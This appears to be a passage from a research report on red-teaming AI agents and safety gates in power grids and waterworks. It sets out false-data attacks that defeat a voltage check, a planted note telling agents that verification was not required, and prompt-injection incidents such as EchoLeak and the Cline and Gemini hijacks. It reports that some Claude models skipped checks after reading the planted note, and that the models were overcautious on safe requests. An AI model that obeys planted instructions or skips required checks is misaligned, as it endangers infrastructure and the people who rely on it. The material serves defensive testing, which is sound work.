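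*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) showed that an attacker can exploit this systematically. In a simulated network with 1,122 meters, an attacker who controlled ten could in most cases put a chosen error into one estimated quantity. The attacker must also know how the network is currently configured, which is hard to find out from outside. Experienced operators may notice something odd, but an automated gate lacks their experience.

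Attackers may find it easier to get in through solar plants than through substations, because solar plants' readings often reach the grid operator through a manufacturer's cloud service. Forescout (2025), a security vendor, reported 46 new vulnerabilities in equipment from three of the ten leading makers of solar inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes an attack in December 2025 that cut communication between at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and their grid operators. The attack stopped the readings but did not falsify them.

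Tests of an agent's own mistakes do not measure this problem. In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) built a checker that compares grid agents' claims with measurements and the laws of physics. In simulation, it kept every voltage within limits on the test days, although simpler checkers came close. These tests used only sound measurements, but an attacker could falsify the measurements the checker relies on. Even with sound measurements, the checker missed most out-of-date messages whose figures agreed with one another.

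### The first attack

Xia simulated a feeder, the part of a grid that carries power from a substation to customers. The model was a standard test network with 123 connection points, or buses, to which Xia added 26 solar plants. Solar plants raise the voltage around them when they export more power, so the operator caps each plant's exports to keep the voltage at or below 1.05 times its nominal value. In the experiment, an agent asked the operator to raise the caps for a few plants at a time.

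Xia kept two models of the feeder. One served as the true grid, which neither the agent nor the gate could see. The other was the operator's twin, built from noisy measurements and written records. After each decision, a separate program calculated what would have happened on the true grid. Because the gate could be wrong in this setup, the test avoids the weakness in Rafy's main test.

The 1,654 requests were designed to be difficult. Every safe one would have left the highest voltage within 1 per cent of the limit, so the error rates apply to borderline requests, not an ordinary day's requests. The rates also come from subsets of the total. The main attack was tested on 147 unsafe requests, and 148 safe requests with sound data were used to measure how often each gate was too strict. Because the study has one author and used one simulated feeder, it is better evidence for the ranking of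 the gates than for the exact percentages.

The simulated attacker controlled everything the solar plants reported and knew the operator's model, but could not alter the substation's sensors or customers' smart meters. The ordinary gate, which combined a digital twin with tests for bad measurements, approved 3 per cent of unsafe requests when the data were sound and 95 per cent under attack.

### Rechecking the claim with other meters

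Xia's new gate still runs the ordinary check. If the request passes, the gate reads four smart meters near the plants and applies one inequality to each:

*y* + Δ*v* ≤ *V* + *t*

The meter's voltage reading is *y*, and Δ*v* is the rise the twin predicts at that meter if the request goes ahead. *V* is the limit of 1.05, and *t* is a tolerance, which Xia set to zero in the main test.

Suppose a request would raise the voltage at one house by 0.014. False reports from the solar plants have led the operator to believe that the voltage there is 1.030, so the ordinary gate calculates 1.044 and approves the request. The new gate uses the reading from the house's smart meter, 1.041, so it calculates 1.055 and rejects the request.

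The same sum explains why the new gate rejects some safe requests. If the true voltage is 1.033, the total is 1.047, which is safe. But a meter that reads 0.4 per cent high shows about 1.037, which brings the total to 1.051, so the gate rejects the request.

The gate also takes a *trial step*. It applies a quarter or half of the request, reads the meters again and compares the actual rise with the predicted one. This is meant to catch errors in the twin's model of the network itself.

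| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, false data | Safe requests rejected, sound data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 3% |
| Ordinary gate with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Ordinary gate with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Recheck using the solar plants' own readings | 82% | 18% |
| Smart meters compared with the estimated voltage | 58% | 4% |
| Recheck using smart meters | 3.2% | 21% |
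| Recheck using smart meters, plus trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

A wider safety margin was a poor substitute for better evidence, because the attacker knew the margin and aimed just inside it, while safe requests near the limit failed. Asking the solar plants again also helped little, since the attacker repeated its false answers.

The comparison in the fifth row used the same smart meters as the recheck, but it checked whether their readings differed suspiciously from the estimate. The attacker could keep that difference small enough to pass for ordinary meter error. The recheck does not use the estimated voltage and checks only whether the reading plus the rise stays under the limit.

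Rejecting 22 per cent of safe requests would be disruptive if that rate applied to all of a utility's traffic, but the rejections clustered near the limit. Without the trial step, the recheck rejected 56 per cent of safe requests that would end within 0.25 per cent of the limit, but only 1 per cent of those that would end between 0.75 and 1 per cent away. An operator could review the rejected requests.

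Xia compared the recheck with the approach many engineers would take, which is to feed the four extra readings into the state estimator and leave the gate unchanged. With both designs tuned to reject about 10 per cent of safe requests, the improved estimator let through 31.9 per cent of unsafe requests and the recheck let through 8.4 per cent. The estimator combined the four untampered readings with many false ones, so they typically removed only about a sixth of the attacker's distortion.

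Giving solar data much less weight in the estimator brought its figure down to 10.4 per cent, close to the recheck's. That works only if the operator knows in advance which source to distrust. The same estimator did better than the recheck when the attacker controlled only the plants making the request, because many untampered solar readings remained.

### The attack on the repair

All these attacks targeted the ordinary gate. Xia then let the attacker choose an attack for each gate. The attacker knew the gate's settings and which meters it would read, but not their readings, and chose from 18 candidates per request. Xia finalized the method before generating 300 new requests, 143 of them unsafe, so the final test did not reuse the cases used to develop the attack.

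The new gate approved 87 per cent of the unsafe requests. The smart meters still gave true readings, but the attacker had found a way to change the second term on the left of the inequality, the predicted voltage rise. The twin calculated this rise partly from the plants' reported output, so the right false reports made it predict only a fraction of the true rise. In the earlier example, a predicted rise of 0.004 instead of 0.014 would give 1.045, and the gate would approve a request that takes the house to 1.055. The trial step missed the problem because the twin still predicted small steps correctly. Both versions of the improved estimator relied on the same prediction, and each approved 98 per cent of the unsafe requests.

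The operator sets the export caps, so it knows them without asking the plants. Xia repaired the check by making the twin calculate the rise from the old and new caps, which blocked this route of attack. In normal operation with sound data, the change moved the predicted rise by at most 0.004 per cent.

Xia then ran adapted attacks on the repaired gates. The attacks got 20 per cent of unsafe requests past the recheck, 36 per cent past the estimator that gave solar data less weight, and 78 per cent past the other estimator. They still worked through smaller distortions, because the predicted rise depends slightly on the estimated state of the grid. Xia had expected at least 90 per cent of these attacks to move the prediction by no more than 0.2 per cent, but only 71 per cent did.

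Adaptation explains only part of the increase from 3.1 to 20 per cent. On the new requests, an attack chosen for the ordinary gate got 11 per cent past the repaired one, and adapting it added nine points. Most of the remaining failures were also mild. Of 39 requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5 per cent, the adapted attacks got 1.7 per cent past the recheck on average, compared with 43 per cent past the estimator with ordinary weights.

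The 20 per cent is best read as a minimum, because the attacker searched a fixed list of candidates and somebody who studied the repaired gate for a few months might think of something that isn't on it. The retest was still well worth doing, because a red team that replayed only the original attacks would have reported 3.1 per cent for a gate that an informed attacker could beat almost nine times in ten.

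A utility can look for this kind of weakness before running any attack by listing who can change each term in the inequality. The list should also cover how the gate chooses its meters. Xia's gate picks the places where it predicts the largest rise. In an earlier test, a version that picked the places with the highest estimated voltage approved 15 per cent of unsafe requests instead of 3.2 per cent, because the attacker could make the most dangerous place look normal.

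### Wrong records without an attacker

A twin also depends on written records of how the network is built, and those are often wrong. Power lines usually carry three *phases*, separate alternating currents on separate wires, and a small solar plant typically connects to only one. *Unbalanced Multi-Phase Distribution Grid Topology Estimation and Bus Phase Identification* (2018) says that up to 10 per cent of phase labels are wrong or unknown in some grids. *A Novel Power-Band based Data Segmentation Method* (2022) describes a field case in which an algorithm flagged 38 of the 450 phase labels on one feeder as wrong, and follow-up checks confirmed 37 of the corrections.

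Xia introduced errors like these with no attacker present. The table shows the share of unsafe requests that each gate approved.

| Error in the records | Ordinary gate | Recheck plus trial step |
|---|---|---|
| Solar plant listed on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| Line's resistance to current understated | 24% | 10% |
| Plant's automatic voltage control off, but listed as on | 12% | 3% |
| Voltage regulator's setting misreported by one step | 14% | 1% |

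Wrong phase labels did the most harm. They make the twin predict the rise on the wrong wire, and the smart meters are no longer independent because the list matching meters to phases comes from the same records. The recheck alone still approved 28 per cent of unsafe requests. The trial step helped here because it tests how the real network responds, but a quarter-size step often produced a discrepancy too small to distinguish from meter noise.

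Whether a data source is independent therefore depends on the fault or attack in question. Smart meters are independent of a hacked solar service but not of a faulty phase list. The solar plants' own readings were nearly as useful as smart meters against a wrong phase label, but useless when an attacker controlled them.

Larger errors were easier to notice. When the records showed a switch in the wrong position, the ordinary gate's test for bad data blocked every request, safe or unsafe, and would go on doing so until somebody corrected the record.

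### Claude models in the agent's place

So far the gates had checked requests without regard to who made them. Xia then had three Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, act as the agent in 1,500 episodes based on 150 grid situations. The models could consult the estimate and the twin, read smart meters, take a trial step, and then approve, reduce, reject or escalate a request. Every tool result carried a label identifying its source.

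The models did not fail as the ordinary gate had, although Xia expected them to because they were given the same estimate and twin. Without any gate, none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with false data caused a voltage violation, whereas a simple script that relied on the estimate approved every request. The models read smart meters in at least 89 per cent of episodes without being told to, detected that the readings were higher than the estimate, and cut back or refused the request.

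This is encouraging, though the set-up made the models' task easier. Few real control rooms would give an agent a separate set of meters and mark the source of every figure, and the attackers did not adapt to how the models behaved. The models were also too cautious, releasing only 68 to 76 per cent of the power requested in safe cases with sound data. The trusting script released 96 per cent with the new gate in place.

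A planted note could also weaken the models' checking. Xia repeated the false-data cases with a note claiming that verification was not required. Opus approved no unsafe requests, but Haiku approved two without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all of them at the plants and none where the twin predicted the largest rise.

| Condition | Unsafe requests | Violations without a gate | Violations with the new gate |
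|---|---|---|---|
| False data | 174 | 0 | 0 |
| False data and a planted note | 87 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong phase label | 69 | 5 | 1 |

Even with the note, wrong records caused more violations than false data. Writing the checking procedure into the prompt did not clearly help. With wrong phase labels, there were five violations before Xia added the procedure and seven after, a difference that could easily be chance. The procedure had to be simple enough to state in words, and a script that followed it exactly still let 6 of 23 unsafe requests through.

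Xia then applied the new gate to decisions the models had already made without knowing about it. The gate removed seven violations, added none, and reduced the power released in safe cases by at most four percentage points. Seven is a small number, spread across three models from one developer, but the gate clearly reduced violations.

### Offering the checker or requiring it

In a later study, Haiku and Sonnet could call the repaired gate as a tool. They were free to ignore it in half the episodes, while in the other half the grid carried out an approval only if the gate had verified exactly the export caps being approved.

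| Agent | Violations when the checker was optional | Violations when it was required |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |
| Script that never calls the checker | 72 of 164 | 0 of 164 |

Requiring the checker did not reduce the models' violations, and the small increases are within the range of chance. Haiku already used the checker in 93 per cent of episodes when it was optional, and Sonnet used it in all of them. Nearly every violation came from a request that the checker had wrongly passed, mostly because of a wrong phase label, so making the models use it more often could not help. Better phase records or a larger trial step might reduce violations.

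The script never asked for verification, so the requirement stopped all 72 of its violations, along with every safe request it made. A utility cannot be sure that next year's model will check as diligently as Sonnet did, or that nobody will plant a more persuasive note. The requirement protects against both risks. In these trials, safely released power was two to five percentage points lower with the requirement, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

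## Experiments with changed operating conditions

In Xia's grid experiments, wrong records led Claude models to cause more voltage violations than an attacker's false data did, although nobody had meant the records to mislead. Other researchers study such failures separately. They take tasks that an agent can often complete, change its inputs, tools or surroundings but not the task itself, and measure how much the agent's performance falls. Such a change is called a *perturbation*.

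| Change | Example at the waterworks | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded request | "What's the chlorine in tank 3?" in place of "Report the chlorine level in tank 3" | Give the same answer |
| Altered data format | A historian update swaps the day and month in dates | Read the dates correctly or ask |
| Failed or slow tool | The historian times out | Try again, then report that the reading is unavailable |
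| Wrong or missing reading | A worn chlorine probe reads low | Compare it with a second probe or a laboratory sample |
| Outdated procedure | A search returns a withdrawn dosing procedure | Check which version is in force |
| Earlier error carried forward | The last shift's summary names the wrong pump | Check the pump against the work order |
| Rule that shifts during a task | The control room lowers the maximum pumping rate while the assistant drafts a plan | Revise the plan |

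Most of the experiments were set in customer service, office work or games, so their failure rates are poor estimates for a waterworks. The experiments are more useful for showing which changes to test and how to score the results.

### Robustness as a ratio

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow a principle from car and aircraft testing, that a robust system should degrade gracefully when conditions worsen. They divide an agent's accuracy under a perturbation by its accuracy under normal conditions, *A*(normal), and cap the result at 1:

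*R*(fault) = min(*A*(fault) / *A*(normal), 1)

*R*(environment) = min(*A*(environment) / *A*(normal), 1)

*R*(prompt) = min(*A*(prompt) / *A*(normal), 1)

Faults include timeouts and error messages from tools. Environment changes include renamed fields and different date formats. Prompt changes reword the instruction without changing its meaning. The overall robustness score is the average of the three ratios.

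Suppose a waterworks assistant completes 80 of 100 test tasks under normal conditions. It completes 72 when tools fail at random, 76 when the data formats change and 60 when testers reword the requests. Dividing each result by 80 gives ratios of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.75, which average to a robustness score of 0.87. A second assistant completes 40 tasks under normal conditions and 40, 42 and 38 under the same three changes. Its ratios are 1, 1 (capped from 1.05) and 0.95, so its score is 0.98. The second assistant is more robust by this measure, but the first completes far more tasks under every condition, so a buyer needs to see both the ratio and the accuracy.

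The ratio can also hide new failures when new successes offset them. If new date formats break eight tasks but the assistant happens to complete four that it had failed before, the total completed falls only from 80 to 76. The ratio is 0.95, but an engineer would still want to review the eight broken tasks, which are one in ten of those that used to work.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. For most models, tool faults and format changes reduced performance only slightly. The models differed much more in how well they handled reworded requests, though the newest ones generally did somewhat better. This is odd, since a timeout seems like a bigger obstacle than a change of wording. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their tests cover only some of the faults and format changes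 an agent would meet in use.

A plant's engineers should check every rewording before the test to make sure it keeps the original meaning. Control-room operators, for example, understand "isolate the pump" and "stop the pump" as different instructions, so an assistant is right to treat them differently.

The study also found that agents often succeed on one run of a task and fail on another under identical conditions. A tester who compares one normal run with one perturbed run can therefore mistake a chance failure for a lack of robustness. In the study, overall reliability, which combines robustness, consistency and the accuracy of an agent's stated confidence, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

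Newer models still answer inconsistently across versions of a question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a group counted only if the model answered all four versions correctly four times each, the average for those five was 85.8 per cent. Small differences between models also grew under this stricter rule. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 percentage points below GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points below it on whole groups.

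Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so the questions were harder for models than a random sample would be. A model that failed one version of a question was only slightly more likely to fail the others, and in most groups with a failure, it answered only one question wrongly. A tester who gets three correct answers about tank 3 therefore has only weak evidence that the model will answer correctly when the question is worded a fourth way.

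### When users and tools are unreliable

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with two kinds of disruption. In *user noise*, the simulated customer gives vague or contradictory instructions, adds irrelevant details or changes the subject. In *tool noise*, a tool fails, returns only part of an answer, gives false or misleading information, or surrounds the useful part with unnecessary text. The tasks remained solvable throughout.

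Accuracy fell by 20.8 per cent on average. The table shows average success rates, calculated from the paper's scores for individual models.

| Tasks | No noise | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 64% | 42% | 56% |
| Food delivery, shops and travel | 41% | 32% | 33% |
| Factual search questions | 36% | 29% | – |

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. The difference is large in customer service but very small in the second row. Their explanation is still plausible. An agent can often guess what a muddled customer meant, but it cannot use general knowledge to work out a chlorine reading that never arrived.

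In Wang and colleagues' tests, tool failures did more damage than any other kind of tool noise. This seems to contradict Rabanser and colleagues' finding that most models cope well with faults, but the two groups produced their faults differently. Rabanser and colleagues inserted them at random with a probability of 20 per cent. If each call fails independently at that rate, three consecutive calls will all fail only 0.8 per cent of the time, so an agent that keeps trying will nearly always get through. Wang and colleagues used a language model to write the noise, with instructions they had tuned to make a strong agent fail as often as possible. If a plant's data historian is down for an hour, every retry during that hour will fail, so the plant's tests should include long outages as well as brief ones.

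In tests on several model families, the harm from noise also depended on timing and was usually greatest in the middle of a task. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent is cautious at the start and has few choices left at the end, but in the middle it readily accepts bad information as support for its plan. At the waterworks, testers could wait until the assistant has concluded that a faulty pump is causing the low pressure, then make the flow meter fail.

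Models that reason at length before answering scored higher in many tests but were not generally more robust. They sometimes mistook noise for a clue and built an elaborate explanation around it. An operator might find such an explanation more persuasive than a short wrong answer.

### Errors that agents accept and pass on

An agent can also receive bad information in a well-formed document that causes no error message. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, an October study, altered one of four things in each test:

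- the user's request
- the written procedure
- the context carried over from earlier work, such as a summary or a saved memory
- the description of a tool and how to use it

Each alteration removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or made something wrong, which gives 12 combinations. If the agent needed a missing fact, it could get full marks by asking the simulated user for it.

The researchers tested ten models under all 12 conditions, using 25 professional tasks in banking, consulting and law and 25 tasks that required several software tools. The professional tasks allow partial credit, so their scores are averages out of 100, while the software scores are percentages of tasks completed. The table shows results for seven models and the average for all ten.

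| Model | Professional, unaltered | Professional, altered | Software, unaltered | Software, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
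| Average of ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the unaltered professional tasks but lost almost half of it when conditions changed. A utility that chose a model by its score on the unaltered tasks could therefore have made a poor choice. More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak, and a model's ranking on one set of tasks hardly predicted its ranking on the other.

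The smaller differences are less reliable because each model attempted each version of a task only once. Kimi-K3's one-point loss is indistinguishable from no loss, and GLM-5.2's large relative loss on the software tasks is measured from a starting score equal to only four tasks out of 25.

In the professional tasks, wrong procedures did slightly more damage than any other alteration, while in the software tasks, missing information in the user's request did by far the most. An assistant at a waterworks could face both problems, for example if an operator asks it to "refill the tank" without saying which one and its search returns a procedure from before the last refit.

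Obvious faults were sometimes less harmful than subtle ones. For the model Hunyuan-3-High, removing a tool lowered success by 5.3 percentage points, while falsely rewriting a tool's description lowered it by 21.1 points, though there were only 19 cases of each. The likely reason is that a missing tool produces an error, whereas a tool with a false description still runs. At a plant, for example, the description might give a flow in litres per second when the tool returns cubic metres per hour.

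Xu and colleagues then read the records of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after completing the original. In 27 of them, the agent never flagged a possible problem. In two it briefly expressed doubt, and in one it reported a problem and abandoned the task without asking the user. It never raised the possibility that someone had altered an instruction, a document or a tool's output. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the final answer.

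Xu and colleagues' audit shows that an assistant can fail without warning its operator, so a plant shouldn't rely on the assistant to express doubt. The audit doesn't establish their broader conclusion that agents rarely notice wrong inputs, because they read only failed runs from one model and would have missed any run in which the agent noticed the problem and corrected it. Only ten of the 30 runs they read came from the professional tasks. If they scored all 300 altered runs on those tasks, the ten can account for at most about three of the 41 points the model lost. In Xia's grid study, by contrast, Claude models often noticed that the estimate was wrong, but they had separate meters to read.

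Alterations also made some successful runs much longer. Hunyuan-3-High used 73 per cent more text fragments on average to complete an altered task. A few runs with long loops pushed up this average, while the median barely changed. A control room should therefore set a time limit for the assistant and test what happens when it expires, because the slowest runs may come when staff most urgently need an answer.

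### Rules that change halfway

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) changed the agent's surroundings while it was working. In their game, the agent moves around a grid, collects three keys and leaves through a door. It sees only nearby squares, and some of what it sees is wrong. Every 25 steps the conditions change, which can make movement less reliable or increase the energy it uses. Every 50 steps the game moves the agent to another square, and after 100 steps the agent's actions become less dependable. The agent receives no list of these rules.

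With every difficulty switched on, four models from OpenAI and Google won between 22 and 50 per cent of games, depending on the model and grid size. A fifth model, Qwen3, won almost none. The best model sometimes differed between grid sizes. GPT-5 mini explored more at the start and usually needed the fewest steps when it won, but it did not win most often.

It is hard to tell how much the changing rules contributed. The main experiment has no matching set of games with stable rules, and successful games by the four stronger models averaged 23 to 85 steps, so most of these probably ended before the change at step 100. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied one difficulty at a time and found that some models did better with moderate noise than with none. But with only five games at each setting, one win changes the win rate by 20 percentage points, so chance could explain many of these reversals.

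The game's design is more useful to a plant than its scores. A tester could lower the permitted pumping rate after the assistant has read the limit but before the assistant submits a plan, then check whether it rereads the limit.

### Training on imperfect conditions

In May, largely the same team that built AgentNoiseBench tried to remove the weakness through training. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. For each practice task, the agent made some attempts under normal conditions and others, up to half of the total, with user or tool noise. When the gap between the success rates with and without noise fell below five percentage points, the training program added more noise and made it more severe.

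The baseline used the same training method without noise. The table shows success rates averaged over six areas, including retail, air travel and food delivery.

| Model and training | Noisy tests | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 14.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 22.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, noisy training | 25.9% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 21.5% | 28.7% |
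| Qwen3-32B, ordinary training | 27.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, noisy training | 32.1% | 37.7% |

Ordinary training improved the agents' results on all the tests but left the ratio of their success under noise to their success under ordinary conditions almost unchanged, at about 0.76 or 0.77. Noisy training made the agents more robust, raising the ratio to about 0.85, and also slightly improved their results on the ordinary tests.

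The way the researchers introduced noise during training strongly affected the results. On noisy food-delivery tasks, the smaller model scored 21.5 per cent with the full method and 16.0 per cent when trained without noise. When every practice attempt was noisy, it scored only 13.25 per cent, barely above the untrained model's 11.75 per cent, probably because the agent had too few successes to learn from.

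The noisy tests came from AgentNoiseBench, and the training noise used many of the same categories, such as failed tools and contradictory users. The results therefore show that agents can learn to handle familiar kinds of disruption, but they are weaker evidence about kinds missing from the training, such as an outdated procedure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real disruptions can be more complex and can change over time. They did not test whether the training made the agents easier or harder to attack. This matters to a utility because an agent that has learned to keep working through odd tool results might also keep working through one planted by an attacker.

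### Mjölnir and Stormbreaker

The US Department of Energy has built two testbeds with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that could bring this kind of experiment closer to a plant. The department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced the first, Mjölnir, in April. Mjölnir tests AI models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. A utility or supplier uploads a model and runs a set of attacks on it. The testbed then estimates how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak confidential data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker compromises it. Because the tests are comparable, a buyer can see which model is more robust and by how much.

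Stormbreaker extends Mjölnir to LLMs and agents. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (July 2026) points out that an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and surroundings as well as its model. A comparison that changes only the model can miss most of these influences. Stormbreaker offers two methods.

In *configuration transfer*, the tester changes one or more parts of the set-up and keeps the rest fixed. For example, a utility could replace one tool with the supplier's new version, keep the model, the instructions and the simulated substation the same, and attribute any difference in the results to the new version.

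In *limit discovery*, the tester makes a scenario harder until the model fails. An assistant that sorts alarms might face ten a minute, then 20, then 40. If it first misses a serious alarm at 40, the utility can compare that rate with the alarm rate on its worst recorded night. The tester should repeat each level many times before treating any level as the limit.

Neither announcement includes results, and none seem to have appeared since. For now, the testbeds are evidence that the department considers such tests worthwhile, but not that any particular model is fit for use in a control room.

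### Attacks during an alarm flood or an outage

A red team could test attacks under normal operating conditions and faults without an attacker, pass the system on both tests, and still miss a serious failure, because many defences depend on something that a fault can remove.

Xia's safety gate needs readings from smart meters that the attacker does not control. If those meters go offline, the gate must either reject every request or decide without them, and an attacker might wait for such an outage or cause one. Human approval took Hossain and colleagues' volunteers about half a minute per request with the best screen, which is too slow if an alarm flood brings a request every ten seconds. A language model that checks another model's actions can time out when the system is busy, and somebody has to decide beforehand whether an unchecked action goes ahead.

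The test for such a failure has four parts. In this invented example, each cell gives the number of unsafe dose changes that get through in 100 simulated shifts.

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 1 | 3 |
| Alarm flood | 6 | 24 |

The attack alone adds two unsafe changes and the flood alone adds five. If the effects simply added up, the bottom right cell, where both occur, would be about 8 instead of 24. The other 16 come from the combination, and separate tests would not have found them. All four cells are necessary, because without the flood-only cell, nobody can tell how many of the 24 unsafe changes the attacker caused.

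The simulated nuclear control room comes closest to measuring how operating conditions affect resistance to attack. With guardrails and an adviser, GPT-5.4-mini's crew withstood almost every attack in a steady plant but lost 29.2 per cent of sessions during a coolant leak. The defence seems to hold only in normal operation, but without failure rates for sessions with no attack, it is unclear how many of those losses the leak alone would have caused.

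The other experiments cover parts of the problem. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka combined several difficulties but did not include an attacker. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out attacks, and Xu and colleagues changed one thing at a time and list compound noise as future work. Wang and colleagues tuned their noise to cause failures, as an attacker might, but they pursued no goal beyond that. Xia tested wrong records and false data separately.

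The case for combined testing with alarm floods and sensor outages at a plant therefore rests mostly on how the defences work. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, makes a related argument for using controlled but active testbeds to judge how agents diagnose problems when conditions drift, tools fail and alerts are noisy, though this too is a recommendation rather than a measured result.

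The seven kinds of change at the start of this section and the eight families of attack make 56 pairs, and testing them all would take too long. The red team can shorten the list by writing down what each defence depends on, such as a meter, a network link or an operator's attention, and removing that dependency while the relevant attack runs. The attacker should know about the outage and be free to adapt to it. Stormbreaker's limit discovery would also suit this work, since a tester could repeat the same attack at increasing alarm rates until the attack succeeds.

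The team should also count blocked safe actions in all four cells, because a gate that rejects every action when its meters fail will stop an operator from raising the chlorine dose when the water needs it.

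## Deployed systems and the case for repeated testing

A pre-deployment test covers one version of a system, with the tools, documents and plant conditions it had at the time. Evidence about what happens after deployment comes from incidents, audits and official guidance. This evidence is much scarcer than experimental evidence, but it concerns systems in use.

### Prompt injection in working products

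In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an indirect prompt injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and files. The attacker only had to send an email. If an employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow its hidden instructions and leak internal data through a link that loaded automatically. Microsoft said no customers had been affected. It fixed the flaw on its own servers without customers having to do anything, which shows that a supplier can change how an assistant behaves inside a utility without the utility's involvement.

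EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, but in February 2026 a real attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding agent, that installed a second agent on developers' machines. Days earlier, the researcher Adnan Khan had shown that a crafted title on a public bug report could hijack the AI that sorted Cline's reports and so expose the credentials for publishing new versions. Cline's maintainers withdrew the release and revoked the credentials.

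The nearest public case with physical effects was in August 2025, when Israeli researchers hid instructions in a calendar invitation and got Google's Gemini assistant to switch off lights, open shutters and turn on a boiler in a flat. Google responded by improving its detection of planted instructions and asking users for confirmation more often.

No public report describes a prompt injection that had a physical effect on a power grid, a waterworks or other infrastructure. This is only mildly reassuring, because few language models have any route to plant controls, so attackers have had few targets. Some cases may also have gone unrecognised. If most utilities cannot reconstruct what an AI system read and did, as Wilden's expert said, they would struggle to tell an injection from an ordinary mistake.

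### AI in the hands of attackers

Several recent reports about AI and infrastructure concern attackers who use AI as a tool, which is a different problem from hijacking a utility's own assistant. CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, reports that in July 2026 attackers used a framework built on open-source AI agents to break into a nuclear safety regulator and at least seven energy companies, stealing data and passwords. The article also describes attacks on water systems serving dozens of small US towns, but says there is no evidence that those attackers used AI. Most of the water systems had industrial controllers exposed to the internet with default or weak passwords.

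In the same article, an executive at the security company TrendAI predicts that AI will disable safety systems and cause physical disasters. The company sells protection against AI attacks, so the prediction is better evidence of what worries the industry than of how likely these disasters are.

Even the victim of an attack may not know whether AI was responsible. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* describes a spam campaign in May against RubyGems, a public library of software packages. RubyGems removed more than 500 malicious packages, which outside researchers attributed to AI agents, but RubyGems said its own evidence could not settle the question. Any count of "AI incidents" therefore depends on how such cases are classified.

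### Why a passed test expires

The supplier may replace the model. GPT-5.6 resisted attacks that imitate a model's private reasoning far better than GPT-5.1 did, but the retraining experiments showed that an update can make a system safer against one attack, weaker against another and less useful at its job.

The tools and instructions around the model may also change, which can affect its resistance to attack. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, resisted every attack in a coding environment but not when it operated a graphical interface. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities on security rules, describes how such changes can bypass a utility's approval process. A supplier may switch on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier, or an employee may connect an approved tool to another data source, without anyone having to file a change request.

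The plant itself also changes, which can cause *model drift*, a loss of accuracy as the data a model receives becomes less like the data it learned from. Drift affects predictive models most directly. For example, a model that learned a pump's normal vibration from two years of readings may raise false alarms after engineers fit a different impeller. An LLM assistant's weights stay the same, but the manuals it searches and the limits written into its instructions may no longer match the equipment. The measured evidence is mostly indirect. Xia's grid experiments show how much damage an outdated record can do, but they compared correct records with wrong ones and did not follow a real plant over time.

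Attackers can also improve their methods after a model has been tested. In CAISI's tests, new attacks written for one model worked far better than existing ones, although the model had not changed. Knowledge of industrial equipment is also becoming easier to obtain. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a report in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against controllers used by water utilities. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports new research that suggests the same trend. These industrial tests did not involve prompt injection, but an attacker who understands the controllers can plant a more believable maintenance note.

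### The joint guidance on AI in OT

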